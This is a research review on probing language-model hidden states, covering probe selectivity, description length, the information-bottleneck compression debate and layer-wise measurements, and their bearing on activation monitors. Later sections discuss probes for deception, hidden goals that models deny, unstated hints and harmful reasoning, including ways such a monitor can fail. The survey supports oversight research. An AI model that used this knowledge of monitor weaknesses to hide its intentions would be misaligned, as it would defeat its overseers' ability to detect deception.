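Researchers who used probes to study grammar in language models disagreed about what a high score shows. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself rather than read the answer from the hidden state. To check this, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity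 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

On the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of real grammatical tags right and 71.2% of random tags, which it could only memorise. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so the extra capacity helped it memorise but barely improved its accuracy on grammar.

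Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between learning a task and reading the answer. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information. Any probe $q$ with log loss $H_q(Y \mid h)$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(Y;h) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid h),$$

and a better probe gives a tighter one, so researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. Pimentel and colleagues followed this argument to an awkward conclusion. If no two sentences share a representation, the representation contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal something about language and nothing about the model. For the last-token states of decoder-only transformers, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues supplies the uniqueness that this argument needs.

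The experiments in the same paper show how far real probes are from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks for each estimate, in eleven languages. Only five languages had a higher part-of-speech estimate for BERT, an early transformer, than for word vectors that ignore context. For Turkish, the BERT estimate was 0.13 bits lower. Under their uniqueness assumption, BERT can't contain less information than the word vectors, so they attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of learning from limited data. In practice, their estimates of mutual information measured what the available probes could learn. They acknowledged that the open problem was to define ease of extraction, and left it to future work.

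Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a definition shortly before. They ask how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without using a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With $K$ possible labels and $t_i$ labels sent after block $i$, the total is

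$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe after training on the first $i$ blocks. A probe that needs many examples compresses the early blocks badly and ends with a longer code.

On ELMo's first contextual layer, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% accurate on random ones, but the code was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 kilobits for the random ones. On the word embeddings below that layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The code for random tags was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173, because the probe had to memorise so much to reach that accuracy.

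Hewitt and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the argument of Pimentel and colleagues: if mutual information makes probing meaningless, then mutual information isn't what probing should measure. A researcher should choose a family of classifiers on other grounds, and training a probe from that family then estimates its $\mathcal{V}$-information. They also offer a correction for comparisons between layers. One probe receives only the input embedding $B$, and another receives $B$ together with the hidden state:

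$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h).$$

In RoBERTa, another early transformer, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers. After the correction, only the part already readable from the embedding had faded, while the part that depended on context lasted into much deeper layers. The correction made no difference for named entities and sentiment. A monitor's score could similarly fall over successive loops because individual words have become harder to read, even though the information the model has computed about the request remains.

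### Which measure suits a monitor

A monitor has to run on every request, so its designer fixes its form in advance, usually as a linear probe. Its performance is therefore limited by the information that this kind of probe can use. The conclusion of Pimentel and colleagues helps to explain why. For any property of the prompt, a classifier with unlimited power wouldn't need hidden states, because it could work from the prompt. Hidden states are worth monitoring because the model has already done computation that a small classifier couldn't do. Using the strongest available probe, as Pimentel and colleagues advise, is still the right way to find out whether a larger monitor would help and to test a claim that information is gone.

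Selectivity matters less for monitoring than for the study of grammar. An operator may not mind if a probe recognises harmful requests by memorising words, provided it also works on new requests. Description length matters more, because examples of real deception are scarce. $\mathcal{V}$-information assumes that the operator finds the best classifier in the family, but a few hundred examples may not be enough to find it. Two layers could offer the same usable information, but a probe could need far more labelled data to extract it from one layer than from the other.

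Researchers can also measure usable information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for families of limited complexity, the error of an estimate from $N$ examples typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times the data halves the error. With enough labelled examples, a researcher can therefore show that a signal has become nearly useless to linear probes. Mutual information between a label and thousands of continuous numbers has no comparably reliable estimator.

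### Refitted and reused probes

A monitor may run at a different depth from the one it was trained on. A refitted probe learns new weights from the hidden states at each depth, while a reused probe keeps the weights it learned at one depth. The reused probe belongs to a family with a fixed direction, so its log loss at a new depth can't be lower than that of the best refitted probe. If the reused probe scores better on test data, the refitted probe probably had too few training examples.

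The table again uses the state $(s,k)$, where $s$ is the warning bit and $k$ is an unrelated balanced bit. The reused probe learned to read the first coordinate. Each row gives the AUROC for detecting $s$ after a different change to the state.

| New state | Reused linear probe | Refitted linear probe | Refitted small network | What would restore detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(k,\ s)$: coordinates swapped | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | New linear weights |
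| $(1-s,\ k)$: sign reversed | 0 | 1 | 1 | New linear weights |
| $(s \oplus k,\ k)$: signal mixed with $k$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | A nonlinear probe |
| $(s \oplus k,\ 0)$: as above, with $k$ at another position | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Reading both positions |
| $(0,\ k)$: signal overwritten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Reading an earlier state |

The last two rows have identical scores. No probe on that state alone could distinguish a model that had discarded the signal from one that had split it between two positions.

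In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) apply a fixed output head and a decoder refitted at each depth to the same hidden states. They caution that the gap between the two results doesn't directly measure missing information.

A reused probe can also fail without any drop in AUROC. Suppose that a monitor flags a request when $w^\top h + b$ is positive, that $b=-4$, and that $w^\top h$ is 2 for harmless requests and 6 for harmful ones. If later loops make every hidden state three times as long, $w^\top h + b$ becomes 2 for harmless requests and 14 for harmful ones. Harmful requests still score higher, so the AUROC remains perfect, but the monitor now flags every request. A new threshold would fix this.

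When refitting works, an operator can store separate weights for each depth using little memory. Training one linear probe on states from all depths is simpler, but it requires one direction that works at every depth. If the sign of the signal reverses on every loop, the difference between the class averages cancels out in the pooled data and the probe learns nothing. Adding the loop number as an input wouldn't help, because the label is the XOR of the signal's sign and whether the loop number is odd or even, which a linear probe can't compute.

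## The dispute over compression in deep networks

The worry that training removes from a hidden state whatever the output doesn't need has a basis in the information bottleneck, a theory older than activation monitors. It describes an ideal representation that keeps what helps to predict the answer and discards the rest. In 2017 two of its proponents reported that ordinary neural networks approach this ideal on their own during training. Other researchers soon disputed the finding, and much of the argument was about whether anyone had measured mutual information correctly.

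### The information bottleneck objective

Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the target that a network should predict, and $T$ a representation of $X$, such as the output of one layer. The best representation minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The first term penalises the bits that $T$ holds about the input, and the second rewards the bits it holds about the target. $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A small $\beta$ favours compression over prediction (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*), and a large one favours keeping detail.

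Suppose the input consists of two independent, balanced bits, $y$ and $s$, and the target is $y$. The table gives the objective for four representations, where lower values are better.

| $T$ keeps | $I(X;T)$ | $I(T;Y)$ | Objective at $\beta = 0.5$ | Objective at $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $y$ only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 |
| $s$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both bits | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −3 |

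The objective is lowest at $\beta = 5$ when the representation keeps only $y$, and at $\beta = 0.5$ when it keeps nothing. Keeping $s$ adds 1 to the objective at every $\beta$, so the ideal representation never contains $s$, even if $s$ is the bit that a monitor needs.

When $\beta$ is large, the representation that optimizes the objective approaches a minimal sufficient statistic, an older idea from statistics. A representation is sufficient if it holds everything the input reveals about the target, and minimal if it can also be computed from any other sufficient representation. In the bent-coin example, the number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic for the coin's bias.

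Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the objective to deep networks. They proposed that each layer should hold as much information as possible about the target and as little as possible about the layer before it. They argued for compression because training data is limited. With $n$ training examples, the estimate of $I(T;Y)$ can be too high by an amount proportional to $K/\sqrt{n}$, where $K$ is roughly $2^{I(X;T)}$. Removing one bit of information about $X$ from $T$ halves $K$, which tightens this bound as much as quadrupling the training data would. They concluded that a network must compress its input to generalise to examples it hasn't seen. This was an argument about what a good network should do, and they did not expect the training algorithms of the time to reach the optimum.

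### Two phases of training

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for compression in a small network that learned a yes-or-no rule. Its input was a string of 12 bits, which gave 4,096 possible inputs. The layers shrank from 12 neurons to 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Each hidden neuron used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and replaced each neuron's output with its bin number. They then counted how often each combination of bin numbers occurred across the 4,096 inputs and calculated the mutual information from the counts. They repeated this for 50 networks with different random starting weights.

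In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining training, up to about 10,000 epochs, they lost information about the input. The training objective did not require this second phase, called compression. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which estimates each weight update from a small batch of examples. At around epoch 350, the average update became smaller than the random variation between batches. From then on, they argued, the weights moved randomly among settings with low training error, and this movement favoured settings that hold little information about the input. They believed that compression largely explained how deep networks avoid overfitting, which is fitting the quirks of the training data.

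When trained on 85% of the possible inputs, the layers mostly kept gaining label information while they compressed. With only 5%, they also lost a significant amount of label information during the compression phase. For monitoring, this suggests that compression, where it happens, could remove a feature that matters for the task if the training data contain too few examples to show that the feature matters.

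### Changing the activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, an update of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because ReLU has no upper limit, they set 100 bins between the lowest and highest activations during training. With this change, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU, using a different estimator, in a larger pair of networks that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

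A model with a single hidden neuron shows why. Its input $x$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the neuron outputs $\tanh(wx)$. The researcher sorts these outputs into 30 bins. As training increases the weight $w$, more inputs push the output towards −1 or 1. The two outermost bins contain about 9% of inputs at $w = 1$, 87% at $w = 10$ and 99% at $w = 100$. The estimated information first rises, as the inputs spread over the bins, and then falls towards 1 bit, because the bin number eventually reveals little more than the sign of $x$. But in exact arithmetic, tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so the neuron's output keeps all the information about $x$ at each of these weights.

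Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause of compression, the randomness between batches. They removed it by training networks on the full dataset at every update, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The average update became smaller than its random variation even in networks that never compressed.

The experiments also found no consistent link between compression and generalisation. A linear network, whose mutual information can be calculated exactly if a fixed amount of noise is assumed, generalised well in one setting and badly in another without compressing in either. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted. These results are fairly strong evidence against compression as a general explanation of why deep networks work. They don't show that networks keep all the information in their inputs, since the ReLU results also depend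 on how activations are binned.

### What the bins measured

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, raised the more basic objection that $I(X;T)$, the quantity in the plots, can't change during training in the way the plots suggest. At any point in training, a network is a fixed function of its input. If the input and activation functions are continuous, $I(X;T)$ is infinite. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, credit this result for all the standard activation functions to Amjad and Geiger. If the input comes from a finite dataset and the activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is, then almost any choice of weights gives every input its own state, and $I(X;T)$ equals the entropy of the dataset. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits in every layer and at every epoch. The theorem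 of Nikolaou and colleagues makes a similar argument for transformers.

Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed this by shrinking the bins. The estimate approached 12 bits throughout training, and the apparent compression disappeared. With wide bins, the estimate falls when the states of different inputs move close enough together to share a bin, so it measures clustering.

To study a version of mutual information that does depend on the weights, they added a little random noise to every hidden neuron. Consider one noisy tanh neuron with four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where only the last belongs to the second class. When the four outputs are far enough apart to distinguish despite the noise, the neuron holds 2 bits of information about the input. As training increases the weight, the outputs for the first three inputs pile up near −1. Once the noise hides the differences between them,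 the neuron holds only 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of the class, because its output still shows which class the input belongs to but no longer shows which of the first three inputs it was.

The same thing happened in a noisy version of the original tanh network. Information in the fifth layer rose until epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, as inputs of the same class clustered. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to rotations prevented the clustering and, with it, the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it.

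Wider networks behaved differently. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and recorded only whether each neuron's output was above or below zero. Even with so little recorded, nearly all of the 10,000 test images had a unique pattern in the hidden layers. Images of the same digit still clustered, as shown by the distances between hidden states and the entropy of individual neurons.

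Clustering is a weaker threat to a monitor than lost information, but it can still make a property harder to detect. A property that varies within a cluster appears only as a small difference between states, as in a contractive loop. A linear probe needs large weights to detect such a difference, and the standard penalty on probe weights discourages them.

### Later measurements

According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the peer review of the Saxe paper with a post titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". The post included a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with two more estimators and again found no compression phase.

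In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found a flaw in how researchers had binned activations in ReLU networks. The largest activations in different layers and epochs can differ by a factor of 100. If one set of bins covers them all, every activation in a layer with small values may fall into the lowest bin. They chose new bin boundaries for each layer and epoch so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values.

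With this method, some ReLU networks compressed and others didn't, although they differed only in their random starting weights. Some compressed before fitting the data. Averaged over 50 networks, the changes mostly cancelled out. Several other activation functions without an upper limit did produce compression on average, including Swish, a close relative of the GELU function used in many transformers. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also produced compression. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

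Lorenzen and colleagues rounded every activation to one of 256 values during training, before passing it to the next layer, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. They trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks on the original 12-bit task. The output layer compressed in both kinds of network, but the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh networks. They also showed that binning can produce impossible estimates. With 30 bins, the estimated information about the label in a ReLU network sometimes increased from one layer to the next, which the data processing inequality rules out.

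They also trained networks on MNIST. When the last hidden layer had only two neurons, the network compressed slightly and reached about 90% accuracy. Networks with wider layers reached more than 95%, and their hidden states kept practically all the information about which image was the input, even at 8 bits per activation. The wide-layer results are probably the better guide to language models, whose hidden states contain thousands of numbers.

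Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, tried to estimate mutual information in a more realistic convolutional network without rounding its activations. The number of examples needed for such an estimate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so they reduced each image and each layer's output to four numbers. They also added slight noise to the network. They saw no clear large-scale compression phase. Different layers seemed to go through different numbers of fitting and compression phases, and the first compression phase coincided with a faster fall in the training loss.

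This method has a serious drawback for questions about monitoring. Butakov and colleagues prove that reducing the dimensions can discard any amount of the relevant information, because the directions with the most variation aren't necessarily the informative ones. A four-number summary could easily miss a faint warning signal in a hidden state.

The evidence remains split. Of the 21 empirical studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list, drawing on an earlier review, six observed a compression phase, six didn't, and nine had mixed results. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) later reported both phases, using a different estimator. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a doctoral thesis by Shwartz-Ziv (spelled "Schwartz-Ziv" in the 2017 paper), maintains that training has two phases but acknowledges that other researchers obtained conflicting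 results.

There is also reason to doubt that saturating neurons, the best-understood cause of compression, have the same effect in transformers. In the tanh networks, each layer's output replaces the previous one, so a saturated layer blurs everything that passes through it. A transformer layer only adds to the residual stream. However, residual connections don't rule out compression, since one of the six studies that observed it, by Darlow and Storkey, used a ResNet, an image network that also has these connections.

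### Training steps and run-time steps

All these experiments followed a layer while its weights changed. Goldfeld and colleagues define compression as a fall in $I(X;T_\ell)$ over the course of training, where $T_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$. Write $I_k(X;T_\ell)$ for the information in that layer after $k$ training steps. The dispute is about whether

$$I_{k+1}(X;T_\ell) < I_k(X;T_\ell)$$

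for a given layer late in training. The worry about latent computation is that

$$I_k(X;T_{\ell+1}) < I_k(X;T_\ell)$$

in a finished model, with $\ell$ now counting layers, loops or continuous thoughts. Neither inequality implies the other. In the networks of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, estimated label information fell steeply from layer to layer before training had begun, and training then increased it. A network could equally well lose information in every layer during training and still pass on what remains intact from the first layer to the last.

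The explanations for compression during training also don't directly apply to loops at run time. Random updates can't compress anything then, because the weights no longer change. Neurons in the tanh networks saturated because their weights grew, but running a loop again doesn't increase its weights. Clustering could still occur, since a contractive loop brings states closer together each time it runs. Results about training epochs can't establish whether trained loops do this, so it has to be measured directly.

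In the bottleneck theory, Tishby and Zaslavsky compared moving up through the layers to lowering $\beta$ step by step, so that each layer discards more detail than the one before. This is a weak analogy for successive loops, because a looped model uses the same weights on every pass, while each layer in their account has its own weights, which training can adapt to its place in the sequence. If an operator runs more loops than the model had in training, training has not optimised the additional states for any trade-off.

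### What the theory would predict for a monitor

Suppose nonetheless that some model did compress its hidden states as far as the theory allows. Let $S$ be a property of the prompt that a monitor should detect, and let $Y$ now be the model's output. If the state $T$ is sufficient for the output, then anyone who knows $T$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from the prompt. The variables therefore form a Markov chain, $S \to T \to Y$, and the data processing inequality gives

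$$I(S;T) \ge I(S;Y).$$

The state must hold at least as much information about the property as the output does. If the prompt determines the output, the minimal sufficient state encodes only the output, so both hold the same amount of information about the property. A monitor reading that state could detect only what an ideal reader of the output could.

The table applies this to three properties, each present in half of all prompts. In each case the prompt determines whether the model replies A or B. The last column is the AUROC of the best possible monitor on a fully compressed state.

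| Property | Reply A when present | Reply A when absent | Bits kept | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, where A is a refusal | 90% | 5% | 0.62 | 0.925 |
| Hidden plan that rarely affects the reply | 2% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Harmful option considered and then rejected | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |

A monitor for harmful requests would still work fairly well, but it would miss the requests that the model wrongly accepts, which an operator most needs to catch. The other two monitors would be close to useless.

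Real language models sample each token from a distribution, which changes the second case. If a hidden plan raises the probability of some reply from 0% to 2% on every prompt, a sufficient state must keep the whole bit that records whether the plan is present, because the exact probabilities depend on it. But that bit improves the prediction of the reply by only 0.01 bits, so under the bottleneck objective, keeping it is better than dropping it only if $\beta$ is above about 99. Under this theory, signals with a slight effect on the output should disappear before signals with a large one as compression gets stronger.

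"Output" has to include everything the state can influence later, so a plan that affects the text 500 tokens from now may already be relevant.

Ordinary training gives only weak reasons to expect compression this thorough. The usual objective scores predictions and has no term for $I(X;T)$. If later layers ignore some direction in the hidden state, moving the state along it doesn't change the loss. Any weight that only writes along that direction then has zero gradient, so gradient descent neither strengthens nor removes the signal there. Weight decay does shrink such a weight, and it is a common form of the penalty that increased compression in the experiments of Chelombiev and colleagues. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the weight halves about every 23,000 steps. Competition for space could also remove a signal, because any overlap with the directions that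 later layers read will disturb their predictions.

Saxe and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing the prediction itself. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 were irrelevant. Information about the relevant inputs rose during training, while information about the irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell as the network learned the task. Total information never went through a compression phase. The network was tiny and linear, and the calculation again assumed added noise, so the result doesn't show how much a language model would discard. It does show that a hidden state can gain information overall while losing the part that a monitor needs, so even perfectly accurate measurements of $I(X;T)$ wouldn't settle the question. A more direct test would train probes for several properties on the same hidden states and check whether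 the properties with little effect on the output fade first.

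## Measurements across layers and written reasoning in ordinary transformers

In an ordinary transformer, a monitor can read a state that has been through more computation either at a later layer of the same token or at the same layer of a later token in written reasoning. Across layers, probe scores usually rise until the middle of the network and then fall somewhat. Across reasoning tokens, the change in scores depends heavily on whether the monitor reads one position or combines many. If extra computation generally erased signals, scores should fall in both cases.

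### The compression valley

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely the hidden states of a single prompt are spread at each layer. Put the states into a matrix $X$ with one row per token. Its singular values $\sigma_j$ measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix-based entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2},$$

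which is low when a few directions account for nearly all of the spread. In Pythia-410M, a small language model that predicts text from left to right, this entropy dips strongly in the middle layers and then recovers. Researchers call the dip a compression valley. It was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to the 1 billion parameters tested, and it deepened during training. BERT, which reads text in both directions, kept a high entropy throughout.

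Newer models have the valley too. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), a study of how to choose layers for speeding up text generation, found that entropy in Llama-3.1-8B drops sharply after the first layer and peaks around layer 27 of 32. It also reports a high-low-high pattern in Qwen3-4B, with the peak at layer 28 of 36.

This kind of compression is different from a fall in mutual information. The formula contains no label, and it compares the tokens of one prompt with each other, whereas a monitor has to tell prompts apart. Four states of length 1 that point in perpendicular directions have an entropy of 2 bits. If the first becomes 100 times as long, the entropy falls to 0.004 bits. The other three states haven't changed, so a probe on any of them would work as before.

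Something close to this happens in real models, according to Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. They ran 7,500 maths problems through six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters. Within the first few layers, the vector at the first token, usually a special marker that begins every text, grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The entropy dropped at the same layers. It has to, because the matrix extends at least as far along that vector's direction as the vector itself does. If $M$ is the squared length of the long vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then

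$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}.$$

When $M$ is 1,000 times $R$, a single direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the spread.

To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward network's contribution to this one vector in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their weight on the first token, also disappeared. Because that token's value vector is close to zero, such heads add almost nothing to the residual stream.

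Skean and colleagues had attributed the valley to next-token training, which they thought leads the middle layers to filter out detail. The ablation gives a more mechanical explanation for most of the drop. The valley also depends on the architecture. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found no clear valley in models with gated attention, which also had much weaker sinks, and Blayney and colleagues found no consistent valley in looped models.

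### Probes work best in the middle

Probes were no less accurate in low-entropy layers. Skean and colleagues tested every layer's states on 32 tasks of classifying, clustering or ranking texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated these tasks on larger models and also trained linear probes at each layer to answer multiple-choice questions and classify the sentiment of sentences. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the network's depth, inside the valley, and was 10–20% better there than in early or late layers. An earlier study of Llama3-8B, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found that lower entropy in the intermediate layers went with better scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects (correlation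 −0.43).

In these results, the layers with the lowest entropy had some of the best probe scores, so entropy can't be used as a measure of what a monitor can read. The results don't establish that low entropy helps probes. The middle layers could suit probes for unrelated reasons, for instance because they represent the meaning of the text and only later layers focus on predicting the next word. Shortening the first token's vector and retraining the probes would test directly whether low entropy helps.

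Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also applied each model's own output head to the same intermediate states, a technique known as the logit lens, and got a different curve. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until 40–60% of the way through the layers and then rose steeply to the end. A newly trained linear probe could therefore find the answer in middle layers where the output head could not. The output head is in effect a probe fitted to the last layer and reused on earlier ones, so it fails in the middle layers mostly because they represent the answer in a different format.

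The later decline of the trained probes probably has a similar explanation. By Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, the final layer still contains the information, but a linear probe has more difficulty using it because the final layers arrange the state around the next token. An ordinary transformer can therefore make a signal harder to read just by finishing its computation.

### Layers for safety probes

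Most of these tasks concern the topic or meaning of a text, and deception might behave differently. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance (50%) in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. Ordinary text classification shows the same pattern with a steeper decline. The best probes exceeded 90% accuracy, although those on the 1.5-billion-parameter models never rose above chance.

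Boxo and colleagues also counted how many directions encode deception. They trained a probe, removed its direction from all the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Some of these directions may reflect quirks of the generated arguments. Even so, overwriting one direction would still leave a retrained probe many others to use, but a monitor that relied only on the overwritten direction could fail.

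Because nobody knows in advance which layer will suit a given behaviour, recent monitors combine several. The probes in *Telling FIBS* read six layers, spaced between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. Every layer was useful on the training data, where even the worst linear probe had a log loss of 0.51, compared with 0.69 for constant guessing. The choice of layer still mattered on new data. In tests on seven models that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, single-layer linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on which of the four deeper layers they read. A probe that read all six layers reached 0.94.

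That comparison overstates the value of extra layers, because the larger probe was a small transformer that also read every token in the last exchange. In a second test, the researchers added one more hidden-goal model and appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" before reading the states. An average of six linear probes, each reading one token at a different layer, had a median AUROC of 0.90, against 0.91 for the transformer probe, so reading more tokens with a bigger classifier added very little to the six-layer average.

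Combining layers also removes the need to search for the best one. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) train a small nonlinear probe on each layer and a final classifier on the probes' scores. The combination matched or slightly beat the best single layer. Such a monitor can also detect a signal that peaks in the middle layers and fades in later ones.

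### Probe scores at every reasoning token

Chrabąszcz and colleagues used their probe to follow written reasoning token by token and predict, from the prompt and the reasoning, whether the response that followed would be harmful. They studied seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma-4 models. Another model, WildGuard, labelled the responses.

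The probe first transforms each token's hidden state into a new vector $z_i$. It can then use only the last of these vectors, average them all, or take the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens so far:

$$\bar{z}_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i.$$

The table gives the AUROC on WildGuardTest, averaged over the seven models. WildGuardTest is a set of prompts that includes many harmful requests. The rows differ in what the probes were trained on.

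| Training data | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts inside a question about whether they are harmful | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| The same, with responses only | 0.533 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Labelled texts as ordinary messages | 0.787 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| The model's own reasoning and responses | 0.855 | 0.954 | 0.960 |
| Mean of all four | 0.720 | 0.913 | 0.925 |

Probes that combined tokens worked well on the same runs, so written reasoning had not erased the signal from the reasoning as a whole. The last-token column alone would suggest that much of it was gone by the end. The probes that combined tokens also did better than monitors that read the reasoning as text. The best of the three language models used as text monitors averaged 0.82.

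The differences between rows suggest that much of the last-token failure comes from a mismatch between training and use. In the first two rows, the probes were trained on the last token of a fixed template but tested on the last token of free-form reasoning. When the probes were trained on the model's own reasoning, the average rose to 0.855, and the score for Qwen3-14B reached 0.934. Two of the scores behind the second row were well below chance, at 0.395 for Qwen3-8B and 0.353 for Qwen3-32B, which means those probes did separate the classes but with the wrong sign.

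Part of the gap remained even with matched training data. Single-token readings are also unstable, with the last-token score changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hidden state in the middle of a sentence has to help predict the next word, which may have nothing to do with harm, so a monitor that reads only that state can miss a signal that was clear a few tokens earlier.

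Chrabąszcz and colleagues gave a classifier the sequence of probe scores from only the first part of the reasoning. Detection of harmful responses improved gradually as that part grew, while predictions of errors in maths problems were close to their best after about 5% of the reasoning. The improvement in harm detection is consistent with the data processing inequality. The model samples its tokens, so the prompt alone doesn't determine whether the response will be harmful, and each sampled token adds information about how the response will turn out.

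Still, the probes were much weaker in the cases where an overseer most needs them. For 3–12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset, the written reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. The probes detected only about 40% of cases where the reasoning and response disagreed, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

### A hint that fades and returns

A property fixed by the prompt gives a cleaner test of whether a signal survives reasoning than the harmfulness of a future response, which can change as the model reasons. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. They kept only the runs in which the written reasoning never mentioned the hint, and trained probes to recover which answer the hint had favoured. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on questions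 from four standard benchmarks, using nonlinear probes because these outperformed linear ones.

In one setting, Qwen3-8B on MMLU with the expert's hint, the probe at layer 20 of 36 identified the hinted answer 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing around the middle, then returned to 95% near the end.

The recovery shows that the model still had the information, most likely in the cache for the hint's own tokens, which later tokens can attend to again. A researcher who had stopped measuring in the middle might have concluded that reasoning erases the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted choice as it approaches its answer. The result comes from one model and one kind of hint, so the curve may look different elsewhere, but it is a clear example of a signal that leaves the current state and survives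 in an earlier one.

At the end of the reasoning, probes recovered the hint with more than 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma on every benchmark and hint type. Llama's scores were lower, though well above chance. Accuracy was high even when the model's answer did not follow the hint. This is evidence against the strictest prediction of the bottleneck theory, that a state just before the answer should discard any information the answer doesn't depend on.

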